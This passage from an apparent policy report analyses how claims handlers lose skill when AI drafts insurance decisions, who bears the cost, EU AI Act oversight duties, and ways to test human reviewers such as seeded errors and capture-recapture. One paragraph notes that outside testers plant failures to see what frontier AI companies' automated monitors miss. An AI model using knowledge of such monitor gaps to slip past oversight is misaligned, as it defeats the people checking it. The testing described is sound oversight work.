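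*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) treats relearning and forgetting separately. In its model, people copy colleagues who seem to be doing better. A group of experts adopts AI only when AI-assisted work is worth more than expert work. But once everyone relies on AI, returning to unassisted work is harder, because the first person to try it starts with almost no skill and may give up before she does well enough for others to copy her.

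With the paper's default settings, the group returns to unassisted work only if the value of AI-assisted work falls below 32% of the value of expert work. If people relearn twice as fast, the threshold rises to 49%, so returning is easier. The speed of forgetting doesn't change the threshold, but it affects how easily a group becomes dependent.

A temporary advantage can lock people in. In simulations, Lambiotte raised the value of AI-assisted work from 60% to 120% of expert work for a while, as a period of low prices might, and then lowered it again. No simulated group stayed locked in when the increase lasted 15 time steps, but every group did when it lasted 17. If people reconsider their use of AI once a week, 17 steps is about four months. That weekly schedule also implies that skills adjust over about five weeks, far faster than in the claims example.

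Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, find a similar gap between the thresholds for adopting AI and giving it up. In their main example, adoption jumps when AI-assisted work is worth about 93% of fully skilled work, and doesn't reverse until that figure falls to about 33%. AI-assisted work becomes less valuable as more people produce similar results, which works against lock-in. This effect matters for writers and designers, but less for an insurer, whose claim decisions don't need to be original.

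Both models describe people who choose for themselves by watching their peers. An insurer can order its handlers to decide some claims without AI, so it is less likely to get stuck relying on AI, but it can't make them relearn quickly.

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) makes the bleakest forecast. It predicts that human skill collapses once AI reaches about 85% of expert ability, and that the loss is then nearly irreversible. The irreversibility follows from an assumption that people with almost no skill learn extremely slowly, but insurers regularly train recruits who have never read a policy. By the paper's own measure, GPT-4 was already past the 85% threshold in March 2023, yet no study of unassisted performance has found a loss on the predicted scale. This doesn't refute the predictions, which are for the long run, but it is a reason not to plan around them.

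### The missing number

Nobody has measured κ for people who check AI output at work. Caosun and Aral assume a value of 0.3. Two other papers, one by Huang and Vishnoi and one by Aouad and colleagues, use their own versions of the rate, also without measuring it. Lambiotte states that the model is not calibrated against data. Frigerio and colleagues cite research that implies unused cognitive skills have half-lives of weeks to months, compared with 2.3 years at κ = 0.3.

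Park and colleagues did fit rates to data. One uses about 20 years of school mathematics scores from 15 countries, but it relates them to the spread of the internet, not to AI use. The rates for colonoscopy, aviation and two other fields each come from a single measurement. For colonoscopy they took the 21% fall in the Polish study, assumed it happened over 12 weeks, and found the rate that reproduces it. In effect,

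rate = −ln(1 − 0.21) ÷ 12 ≈ 0.02 per week

A formula with one unknown can always be made to fit one measurement, so the fit doesn't test the model, as the paper acknowledges. The measurement is also disputed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* points to an earlier randomised trial in which the same kind of AI didn't improve detection at all, which makes it harder to explain how doctors could have become dependent on it. For aviation, Park and colleagues treated a 38% failure rate among pilots in a simulator as a 38% loss of skill over 20 years, which assumes that all the pilots could once do the task.

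The claims example gives very different answers depending on which of these rates the analyst uses. The AI error rate here stays at 2%.

| Source of the rate | Yearly rate (κ) | Half-life | Net benefit after one year | Net benefit reaches zero | Five-year present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to pilots | 0.024 | 29 years | $4.1m | after 46 years | $15.6m |
| Assumed in the claims example | 0.3 | 2.3 years | $2.6m | after 3.7 years | $5.6m |
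| Fitted to colonoscopy | 1.04 | 8 months | $0.2m | after 1.1 years | −$2.7m |
| Half-life of three months | 2.8 | 3 months | −$1.7m | after 5 months | −$6.0m |

An employer could estimate the rate by testing the same people without AI several times. Caosun and Aral suggest randomly varying how much AI different workers in a firm use and testing their unassisted performance at the start and every six months. Huang and Vishnoi explain how to combine such tests with records of how often each person used the AI. They recommend choosing the unassisted tasks at random, because handlers who pick for themselves may keep the easy claims and give the AI the hard ones.

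With full skill set at 1, the skill equation can then be solved for κ:

κ = −ln[(S − (1 − u)) ÷ u] ÷ t

If handlers who give 80% of their work to the AI score 95% of their original level after one year, κ is about 0.06 and the half-life is about 11 years. But if the true score could be anywhere from 92% to 98%, the half-life could be from 7 to 27 years. A third year of testing with the same margin of error would narrow this range to between about 9 and 14 years.

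Repeated tests also show whether the decline is levelling off. To find out how quickly handlers regain the skill, the employer would have to keep testing some of them after they stop using the AI, since people may relearn a skill much faster than they lost it.

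## Finding who bears the cost

An insurer could measure how fast its claims handlers lose skill and still choose not to prevent it, because other people bear much of the cost. Customers lose money when a reviewer misses a wrongly refused claim. Handlers lose skills that another employer would have paid for, and other insurers find fewer trained people to hire.

### Dividing the loss

In the worked example, a missed error costs $5,000 on average, whoever bears it. Suppose half the missed errors are $5,000 overpayments and half are wrongful refusals of $5,000 claims. A wrongly refused customer loses the $5,000, and because he can't afford to repair the leak, the spreading damp costs him another $10,000.

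| Gain or loss per missed error | Overpayment | Wrongful refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | −$5,000 | +$5,000 | $0 |
| Customers | +$5,000 | −$15,000 | −$5,000 |
| Everyone together | $0 | −$10,000 | −$5,000 |

If no refused customer ever complains, missed errors cost the insurer nothing on average, and a business case that left them out would correctly forecast the insurer's profits. A firm may leave out costs that fall on other people when it is only estimating its own profit, though it still owes the refused customers what their policies promised. A government's social appraisal has to count everyone's losses, so it is a mistake to present the firm's calculation as one.

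The cost of lost skill is shared too. If a handler who is out of practice produces $10,000 less for her next employer, and it therefore pays her $6,000 less, she bears $6,000 of the loss and the employer bears $4,000. An analyst who added her lost pay to the full $10,000 of lost output would count the $6,000 twice. The split depends on how closely pay follows skill.

### Skills that workers can take with them

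Gary Becker argued in 1962 that firms in a competitive labour market pay nothing for general training, which builds skills equally useful to other employers. As Singh and colleagues summarise the reasoning, any employer will pay a trained worker what her skill is worth, so the firm that trained her must match that pay or lose her.

For example, 150 hours of practice on old claims costs the insurer about $6,750 in a handler's pay. If the practice makes her work worth $10,000 more to any insurer, a competitor can offer her up to $10,000 more, and her employer never recovers the $6,750. She would gain from the practice even if she paid for it by accepting lower pay in the meantime. In Becker's account, the training therefore still happens, but the worker pays for it. Firms help pay only for skills that are useless elsewhere, such as knowing how to use the insurer's own software.

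By the same logic, when handlers lose general skills, the insurer gets less from them but can also pay them less. If handlers foresaw this, they would ask for higher pay before taking the job, shifting some of the cost back to the insurer. But they may be no better than their employer at noticing the loss.

Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke replied in 1999 that real labour markets are less competitive than this. Changing jobs takes time, and other employers can't easily tell how skilled an applicant is, so pay often rises less than output does. If the practice makes the handler's work worth $10,000 more but raises her market pay by only $2,000, her employer keeps $8,000 and can profitably spend the $6,750. But if there is a 20% chance that she leaves before the employer gets anything back, its expected gain falls to $6,400, which is too little to cover the cost of the practice.

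If every handler's letters come from the same AI system, competitors would find it harder to pick out the good handlers. Employers would then keep more of the return on practice, but handlers would have less reason to practise in their own time.

### Competing for workers by building their skills

Singh and colleagues bring these arguments together in a model with two periods. In each period the firm chooses a level of engagement, h, which is how far it involves the worker instead of leaving the task to the AI. When the AI works, output is

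α + δh(s − α)

where α is the AI's capability, s is the worker's unassisted skill and δ is how strongly her involvement affects the result. When the AI fails, output is just s. The model concentrates on workers who are less skilled than the AI, so involving them lowers output today. With α at 0.9 and δ at 0.5, fully involving a worker whose skill is 0.6 lowers output from 0.9 to 0.75. In return she has more skill in the second period.

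If workers can't leave, the firm invests in their skill only as fallback capacity for when the AI fails, and only up to the level worth having for that purpose. In one of the paper's illustrations, the AI's capability starts at 0.5 and the firm aims for a skill of about 0.25. It fully involves workers who start below about 0.22 and doesn't involve those who start above about 0.29 at all, letting their skill decline. The least skilled get the most practice because they have the most to learn and the firm can pay them less.

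The AI in that illustration fails 45% of the time in the first period and 35% in the second, which no insurer would accept. If the failure rate is the same in both periods and nothing else changes, the firm stops investing in anyone's skill once the AI fails less than about 14% of the time. In the model, however, a failure costs the firm only its ordinary revenue. A loss like the insurer's $100 million storm, which the model leaves out, could justify maintaining skill even if the AI almost never fails.

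The results change when two firms compete for the same workers. Both pay the market wage, so a firm attracts people by offering work that builds their skills. Each firm then has a reason to invest in the most skilled of the workers who are still below the AI's level. Involving someone whose skill is 0.85 lowers output only from 0.9 to 0.875, and extra skill raises her future pay by more than it would raise a beginner's. Investment can therefore shift from the least skilled of these workers to the most skilled.

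| | Workers can't leave | Two firms compete for workers |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the most practice | The least skilled | Often the most skilled of those below the AI's level |
| Effect of a more capable AI | None | More practice |
| Effect of a more reliable AI | Less practice | More or less practice |

Under competition, a more capable AI leads to more practice because workers have more to learn from it. A more reliable AI gives workers fewer failures to practise on, but it also makes each worker the firm attracts more profitable. Either effect can be larger, so practice can rise or fall as reliability improves.

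Competition doesn't always help. If workers pay little attention to how much skill a job builds, firms invest less than they would if workers couldn't leave, as Becker predicted. Two identical firms can also end up with one building skill and the other hiring the people the first has trained. In the paper's example, the hiring firm earns 3.6% more per worker. The example shows that this outcome is possible but not that it is likely, because its AI fails 72% of the time in the first period.

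The model also assumes that workers know which job will build their skills and prefer it. METR had trouble finding programmers willing to work without AI, which suggests otherwise. Turning down a few slow tasks is different from choosing a career, but an insurer that made its claims handlers practise without AI might find it harder to recruit them.

### Who trains the next reviewers

New recruits create a larger version of the same problem. If training a recruit costs $20,000 and makes her work worth $30,000 more over the following years, it is worthwhile. But if half of all recruits move to a competitor as soon as they are trained, and the rest are paid no more than before, the insurer gets back an average of only $15,000 per recruit. Each insurer would do better to hire people the others have trained, but if they all try this, there will be no trained people to hire.

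Becker argued that trainees pay for their own training. Junior handlers used to do this partly by handling routine claims for modest pay. When AI takes over those claims, juniors have much less to offer in exchange for an expert's time.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models this exchange across generations. People spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Novices do routine tasks for an expert and pick up her tacit knowledge, practical skill that nobody can fully write down. In the next period they are as skilled as she was.

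If each expert needs four novices and there are as many novices as experts, only the top quarter of experts can work, and every novice learns from one of them. If AI takes over enough routine tasks that an expert needs only two novices, the top half of experts can work. Output rises immediately, and every novice still has a job. But novices' mentors now rank, on average, at the 75th percentile of experts instead of the 87.5th, so the next generation of experts is less skilled than it would have been.

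The best experts have no reason to prevent this. Novices would pay to learn from them but have no savings and can't borrow against skills that a lender can't verify or seize. The most they can offer is free work, which AI makes less valuable. Experts therefore ignore part of the future income their teaching would create. In Ide's model, the automation can leave current and future generations worse off overall.

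But if AI reduces the supervision each project needs, the best experts can run more projects and may teach more novices. Ide thinks the early evidence fits displacement better than this expansion, but acknowledges that there is little direct evidence on whether AI changes whom junior workers learn from. In the main model, people learn only from their mentors. The customer-support agents seem to have learned from their AI's suggestions too, so AI might pass on some of what the best experts know.

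### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

Employment of young US workers has already fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15%.

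The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to support their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they allow for how much education each occupation requires, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Another objection is that higher interest rates made firms cut hiring. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the same economists reply that rates affect employment in general but don't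 explain why entry-level jobs suffered most. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked. Their summary of the latest figures, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they are calculated.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, reviewers wouldn't necessarily become scarce. The insurer in the worked example needs only a third as many handlers once they review drafts, so it could hire 19% fewer juniors and still have more than enough. It would run short only if it cut recruitment by more than its need for handlers fell, or if the juniors it hired spent their time approving drafts and never learned to decide a claim.

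### Liability and insurance

Liability returns some of the customers' losses to the insurer. Suppose a share q of wrongly refused customers challenge the decision, and the insurer has to pay both the $5,000 claim and the $10,000 of further damage. Its average cost per missed error is then

½ × $5,000 + ½ × (q × $15,000 − $5,000) = $7,500 × q

The first term is the overpayments. The second is the compensation for wrongful refusals, minus the money the insurer saved by refusing. If nobody challenges a refusal, the average error costs the insurer nothing, as in the table. If one in five wrongly refused claimants does, it costs the insurer $1,500, well below the $5,000 it costs everyone combined.

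Who bears the cost can determine whether the insurer maintains its handlers' skills. In the worked example, a 20% loss of skill adds 120 missed errors a year, which cost society $600,000 in total. Practice to restore the skill costs about $75,000, so it is clearly worthwhile for society. But the insurer gains from paying for it only if more than about 8% of wrongly refused customers win full compensation.

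Liability insurance can remove the incentive again. With one customer in five challenging a refusal, the 120 extra errors cost the insurer $180,000 a year, so the practice pays for itself. If the insurer then buys a policy with a fixed premium that covers the further damage but not the claims themselves, its share falls to $60,000, which is less than the practice costs. The policy would restore the incentive if the premium depended on how well handlers caught seeded errors, or if the insurer had to pay the first part of each loss itself.

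Making the insurer liable only for refusals also encourages it to approve doubtful claims, because overpaid customers don't sue. That would protect some customers, but all of them would eventually pay for it through higher premiums.

### What the EU AI Act requires

A legal duty of oversight can apply even when no customer complains. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A deployer whose reviewers had lost their competence would arguably breach Article 26, but neither article sets how often reviewers must be tested or requires them to practise without the AI.

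These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, partly because the technical standards companies need for compliance were late. For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and credit assessment, the starting date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The 2024 list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance but not household claims, so the insurer in the example would probably be exempt even after the duties take effect.

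Article 4 covers all deployers, but the July amendment weakened it. Deployers used to have to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now they have to take measures to support its development. According to the regulation, the stricter duty was a burden, particularly for smaller firms. Knowing how AI works helps a handler judge when to be suspicious of a draft, but it won't help her remember how an exclusion applies.

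Providers also have some responsibility for training. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that Article 9 requires them to train deployers "where appropriate". The article covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A provider could build a system that makes handlers attempt a decision before they see the draft, much as the tutor designed to protect learning made students work for their answers. But it cannot control whether the insurer gives handlers time to practise.

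The European Commission commissioned a cost estimate before it proposed the Act. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, put the cost of human oversight at €7,764 for an average AI system:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| A tenth of a data scientist's time for a year | €6,400 |
| Additional software | €500 |
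| 27 hours of staff time at €32 an hour | €864 |

Eight of the 27 hours, worth €256, are for staff training. The estimate includes nothing for practice without AI or for testing whether reviewers still catch errors. Renda and colleagues warned that the cost was hard to estimate because nobody yet knew what kind of oversight the law would require. They were also pricing an average system, not a claims office. Even so, giving the insurer's 11 handlers 150 hours of practice each would take 1,650 hours, about 200 times the training in the estimate.

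## Measuring oversight after deployment

The EU's AI Act requires competent reviewers but doesn't say how to test them, so an insurer that wants to know whether its claims handlers still catch errors has to design its own tests. It needs to measure how well the handlers work before the AI is introduced, how many errors they catch while using it, how well they manage without it, and what harm results from the decisions they approve. It can then replace the assumptions in its business case with the results.

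### Before launch

Besides auditing a sample of manual decisions, the insurer should test each handler before launch by having her decide some old claims on her own and review some AI drafts with known mistakes. Otherwise, if she scores 75% two years later, the insurer won't know whether she has got worse.

These tests need enough claims with settled answers to supply later rounds. Handlers may remember reused claims, but new claims may happen to be harder. The insurer can avoid both problems by dividing its old claims into several sets and giving different handlers different sets in each round. A six-hour test for 11 handlers costs about $3,000 in pay, plus the time experts spend settling the answers.

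### False weapons in real baggage

Once the AI is in use, the most direct way to test human checking is to add known errors to the AI's output and count how many the checkers catch. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener presses a button if she suspects something. The system immediately shows her whether the item was fake, and if it was, she inspects the bag again without the added image.

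In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,199,838 of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with results from nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners who did better on the false images also did better on the real items. Overall, screeners found 79% of the real items and a larger share of the false images. Some false images look artificial, which makes them easier to spot.

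The scores are therefore better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real weapons get through. Trends in the scores can also be misleading. Average scores rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or because they had started to recognise the images.

It takes many test images to tell individual screeners apart. At first, each screener needed about 93 in six months to reach a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. The number rose to 189 as average scores rose and screeners became harder to distinguish. A reliability of 0.9, which is preferable when a bad score has consequences for the screener, would have required 357 images at first and 728 by the end.

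If the insurer plants errors in 1% of its 100,000 drafts, each handler sees about 90 a year. The combined results are enough to estimate the office's error-catching rate (d) to within about three percentage points, but an individual's rate only to within about ten. If each planted error takes 20 minutes to prepare and ten to review, the programme costs $22,500 a year in staff time. The planted errors should copy mistakes the AI has made, and the software must stop any letter containing one before it reaches a customer.

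The insurer also has to count false alarms. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models reviewers who catch 50% of errors while rejecting 5% of sound work. With no more skill, the same reviewers would catch 79% of errors if they were willing to reject 20% of sound work.

Feedback can also lead reviewers to overlook real problems. A screener who learns that a bag contains no false item may assume the bag is safe. A handler could similarly dismiss a real doubt. The insurer should therefore tell her about a seeded error only after she has finished with the claim.

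### When reviewers know it is a test

People often do better when they know someone is testing them. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. They missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same cases in a laboratory session, they missed 12%.

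In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were being studied, and half of the cases contained cancer, compared with about 1% in the clinic. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences, but a hospital that relied on the laboratory result would have believed its radiologists caught 88% of cancers when they caught 70% in the clinic.

An employer can use this gap to estimate how closely reviewers check at work. The error-catching rate is roughly attention times recognition, and reviewers look at everything closely in an announced test, so their score there mostly reflects recognition. If they catch 88% of errors in an announced test and 70% at work, their attention at work is about 0.8. If only the rate at work falls the next year, they are probably checking less carefully. If both rates fall, they have probably lost skill.

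Hiding a test from the people being tested takes effort. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, describe how a Houston laboratory mixed 973 invented cases with real police evidence. Analysts recognised 51 of the 901 they had completed by the end of 2018. One gun came from the laboratory's own reference collection. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so staff started filling in forms with their other hand.

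The laboratory gives a gift card to any analyst who identifies an invented case. These identifications help staff make the next case more convincing, but the reward also encourages analysts to look for tests. Hundl and colleagues suggest that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff. Analysts completed all 901 cases satisfactorily, which is reassuring but means the results can't be used to identify weaker analysts.

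Frontier AI companies don't seem to test their human reviewers this way. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that outside testers have planted failures to see what the companies' automated monitors miss, but that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. It proposes planting flaws before they reach either the monitors or the reviewers, and measuring how many get past both. An insurer that uses software to screen drafts before its handlers see them could do the same.

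### A second reviewer

Seeded errors only test whether reviewers catch mistakes that somebody thought to plant. The insurer can estimate how many of the AI's real errors get through by having two people review the same drafts independently. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals, and software engineers have used it since 1992, according to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

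Suppose reviewer A finds 40 errors, reviewer B finds 30, and 20 of them are the same.

| | B found | B missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A found | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| A missed | 10 | 10 (estimated) | 20 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 60 |

B's 30 errors serve as a test of A, who found 20 of them, or 67%. If A finds 67% of all errors, the 40 she found are 67% of the total, so

total errors = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

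Together they found 50 errors, which leaves ten that both missed. The 67% is based on only 30 errors, so sampling error means A's true rate could be anywhere from about 49% to 81%.

A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes the errors B missed were no harder for A to find than the ones B caught. Suppose the drafts contain another 40 errors in which the AI misapplied an exclusion, explained it convincingly, and fooled both reviewers. None of the counts changes, so the estimate is still that there are 60 errors and A catches 67% of them, when there are actually 100 and A catches 40%.

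In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. Together they found 93. All the systems missed the other seven, which were places where Litvak had deleted information, so comparing their findings would not have revealed those errors. In a claims office, the equivalent might be a draft that leaves out a payment the customer was owed.

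Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam likewise found in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that the method underestimates how many faults remain. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concluded that no version is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. The analyst should therefore usually treat the 67% as an upper limit. The main exception is when reviewers look for different things, for example if one checks amounts and the other policy terms. They will then find few of the same errors, and the 67% will be too low.

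The second reviewer must not see the first reviewer's corrections. Ideally, the second reviewer also decides the claim from the file without seeing the AI's draft letter, since a persuasive letter could mislead both reviewers. Both may still miss an exclusion that neither knows about. At an AI error rate (p) of 2%, reviewers need to check 3,000 drafts to find 60 errors. A second review of those drafts costs $22,500 at ten minutes each, and deciding the claims from scratch costs $67,500 at 30 minutes each.

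### Working without the AI

The insurer can measure how well handlers work unassisted during normal work by having its software withhold the draft from a random 1% of claims. Handlers spend 20 extra minutes on each of these 1,000 claims, which costs $15,000 a year. Having an expert decide the same claims, so that the handlers' decisions can be scored, costs another $22,500.

The software should choose the unassisted claims after they arrive, and handlers shouldn't be able to decline them. METR is considering giving everyone the same fixed tasks because programmers held back tasks from its trial. A handler can still paste the file into another chatbot, so the insurer may have to block other chatbots too. Unassisted claims also give handlers practice. This hardly matters if 1% of claims are unassisted, but at 10% the practice might prevent some of the loss the test is meant to measure.

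Switching the AI off for a whole team shows whether there are enough staff and whether anyone can find the old letter templates, which tests on single claims can't show. In six hours, a handler can review 36 AI drafts or decide 12 claims herself. Each handler therefore leaves 24 drafts unreviewed, which take four hours to clear, so a day without AI costs the office about $2,000. If managers announce the day in advance, staff will prepare for it. If the AI stays off for weeks, they will get back into practice, as may have happened in the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, so the insurer should report the first day's results separately.

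Outages provide the same test without warning and at almost no cost. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok went down at once, as Walker (2026) reported in *Widespread AI outage underway*, so users of one couldn't switch to either of the others. The insurer should record exactly when an outage starts and ends, then have an expert score the claims decided during it and a sample of claims decided during the same hours in ordinary weeks.

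*Beyond Code* (2025) used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in a similar way. Novice programmers' productivity fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended, while more experienced programmers showed no significant change. The result suggests that novices depended on ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that they had lost a skill, since they may never have had it.

Outages also don't happen at random. ICTbusiness reports in *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* that disruptions to Claude clustered around surges in demand and new model releases. A storm could overload the AI and bring in unusually difficult claims on the same day, so handlers would make more mistakes even if they had lost no skill.

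### Harm that appears later

Tests can't show how much damage missed errors do, so the insurer has to connect each decision to what happened afterwards. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a record for AI-generated research that would also suit a claims office. The record lists what kind of human review each output received, how much AI helped with the review, what defects the output had, how serious they were, and when somebody discovered them. The insurer should also save the AI's version number, its original draft and the handler's changes, so that it can still trace a complaint back to the draft a year later.

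Measuring later outcomes can change a study's conclusion. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports on an experiment at Alibaba in which using an AI assistant in customer service reduced the share of customers who gave dissatisfied ratings by 5.4 percentage points, from a baseline of 35%. But the share of customers who returned within three days hardly changed, which suggests that agents were not solving more problems.

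Overpaid customers rarely complain, so the insurer needs to audit a random sample of payments as well as refusals. It should compare claims of the same age, because mistakes in newer decisions have had less time to come to light.

### When the AI changes

If the AI changes during the year, the insurer may mistake the effect of an upgrade for a change in its handlers. Vendors may not announce every change, so the insurer can run the same 200 old claims through the system each week and investigate if the answers change. Gan and Gan recommend also testing automated tools on fresh cases from current work, which can reveal that the work has moved beyond what the tool handles well.

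To compare handlers over time, the insurer can keep half of its seeded errors similar from year to year. It can base the other half on the AI's latest mistakes. It should report results separately for each type of error, because an upgrade can change how common each type is.

The analyst can then update the business case with the measured values. In the worked example, each percentage point of d is worth $100,000 a year. If handlers catch 70% of seeded errors but the second review suggests they catch 55% of real ones, the seeded errors are probably too easy. The analyst should use 55%, which lowers the net benefit from $3.3 million to $1.8 million. Even 55% may be too high, because the two reviewers may have missed the same errors.

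### Withholding AI from patients and customers

Measuring unassisted performance can mean giving someone a worse service. If an AI finds cancers that doctors miss, a patient examined without it may be harmed. Withholding the AI is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether it helps, or when an organisation can't give it to everyone at once. Gan and Gan propose introducing the AI to every team, in random order. Delaying it further only for research needs a stronger reason.

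Often researchers don't have to withhold the AI from patients. They can use old cases, or invented patients like those in the mammography study, which had approval from an ethics board and written consent from the radiologists. Or a doctor can write down her own conclusion and then see the AI's before she acts. The patient benefits from both, though the doctor may try less hard if she knows the AI will check her. This approach is harder with a colonoscopy, because the doctor might have to examine the patient twice. A colonoscopy trial that withholds the AI should ask for patients' consent and stop if they clearly do worse without it.

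The insurer can use the same safeguard for claims. After a handler decides a claim without AI, the software compares her decision with the hidden draft and sends any disagreement to a colleague before the letter goes out. Urgent claims, such as those from families without heating, should stay out of the experiment.

The insurer should tell handlers that it plants errors in drafts and how it will use their scores, even if it doesn't tell them which drafts contain the errors. If the tests show that handlers have been missing wrongful refusals, the insurer should reopen similar claims, since some of the customers who made them have probably lost money.

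### What to add to a productivity trial

Most research on human oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). A productivity trial with a real employer already has a comparison group and access to staff, so adding measures of oversight costs much less than starting a new study. Suppose an insurer larger than the one in the worked example randomly chooses 60 of its 120 handlers to get AI now and gives it to the rest after a year.

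| When | What to measure | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Accuracy on six old claims without AI; errors caught and false alarms on 20 AI drafts, ten with seeded errors | Both groups |
| Throughout the year | Share of seeded errors caught in normal work, with errors in 1% of drafts | AI group |
| Months 6 and 12 | The tests from before launch, with new cases | Both groups |
| Six months after each decision | Complaints, reopened claims and an expert audit of a random sample | Both groups |

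The comparison group needs a short introduction to AI drafts before each test. The difference between the groups at month 12 then estimates how a year of using AI affected both unassisted performance and the ability to recognise errors. Comparing the AI group's test scores with its results in normal work roughly indicates how much the group misses through inattention. The experts who audit decisions shouldn't know which group made them.

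Ten seeded errors for each of 60 people makes 600 per group, just above the roughly 550 needed to detect a fall from 80% to 70%. The six unassisted claims would reveal only differences of about ten percentage points or more. Each round takes a little over six hours per person, so three rounds for 120 people cost about $100,000 in pay. The last round must happen before the comparison group gets the AI. If there is money for only one round after launch, it should be at month 12, because a slow loss of skill may be too small to detect at month 6.

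## Deciding whether to maintain skill, pay for checking or drop the human check

Once the insurer has measured how often its AI is wrong and how many of those errors its handlers catch, it has to decide how much oversight to pay for. It can keep up handlers' skills through practice, pay for more careful checking, have people check only some drafts, or send out the AI's letters unread. It could also stop using the AI for some kinds of claim. Chowdhury, Ding and Nwankwo (2025), in *A Simple Model for AI-Induced De-skilling*, found that it can be best to use AI for some tasks whenever possible and never for others, depending on how often the task comes up, how fast the skill fades and how often the AI is available.

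### What a check is worth

A human check is worth keeping if the expected loss it prevents, p × d × L, exceeds its cost, which is $7.50 in the claims office. At p = 2%, d = 80% and L = $5,000, a check is worth $80. If p falls to 0.1% and d to 30%, it is worth $1.50, so the insurer loses $6 on every draft it checks, or $600,000 a year on 100,000 drafts. If a missed error costs $50,000 instead, the same check is worth $15. The insurer could therefore stop checking drafts for small claims and keep checking those for large ones.

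A similar rule covers spending to improve the checking. A programme pays if

N × p × L × (d with the programme − d without it) > cost of the programme

where N is the number of drafts a year. The comparison is with what d would otherwise have become. If d falls from 80% to 75% despite the programme but would have fallen to 70% without it, the programme has gained five points.

| AI error rate | Value of one point of d, per year | Points needed to cover $75,000 | Points needed to cover $500,000 | One check at d = 80% | One check at d = 30% |
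|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $100,000 | 0.75 | 5 | $80 | $30 |
| 1% | $50,000 | 1.5 | 10 | $40 | $15 |
| 0.1% | $5,000 | 15 | 100 | $4 | $1.50 |

The $75,000 covers 150 hours of practice on old claims for each of the 11 handlers. To recover its cost through caught errors, a $500,000 programme has to keep d five percentage points higher than it would otherwise be if p = 2%, and ten points higher if p = 1%. If p = 0.1%, it can't recover its cost this way.

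Tests can show which kind of spending would help. Handlers who catch errors in announced tests but miss them at work need more time per draft or a better reason to look for errors. Five extra minutes per draft would cost $375,000 a year, which is worth spending when p = 2% if it raises d by about four points. Handlers who miss errors even in announced tests need practice.

Both rules leave out the harm reviewers do by rejecting sound drafts. If handlers reject 10% of them, as the experts in *EduPanel* did, the rewriting and the new mistakes add about $7 to the cost of each check. With d at 80%, this raises the AI error rate at which checking breaks even from about 0.2% to nearly 0.4%.

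The rules also leave out fallback capacity. In the earlier example, a long AI failure after a storm had an expected cost of $2 million a year. Practice costing $75,000 would pay for itself if it cut that cost by 4%, even if nobody checked drafts. An insurer could therefore reasonably stop checking drafts but keep its staff in practice.

### If the AI does better alone

All this assumes that human reviewers improve the AI's results. If the AI performs better without them, an insurer that spends money on oversight skill may make its decisions worse.

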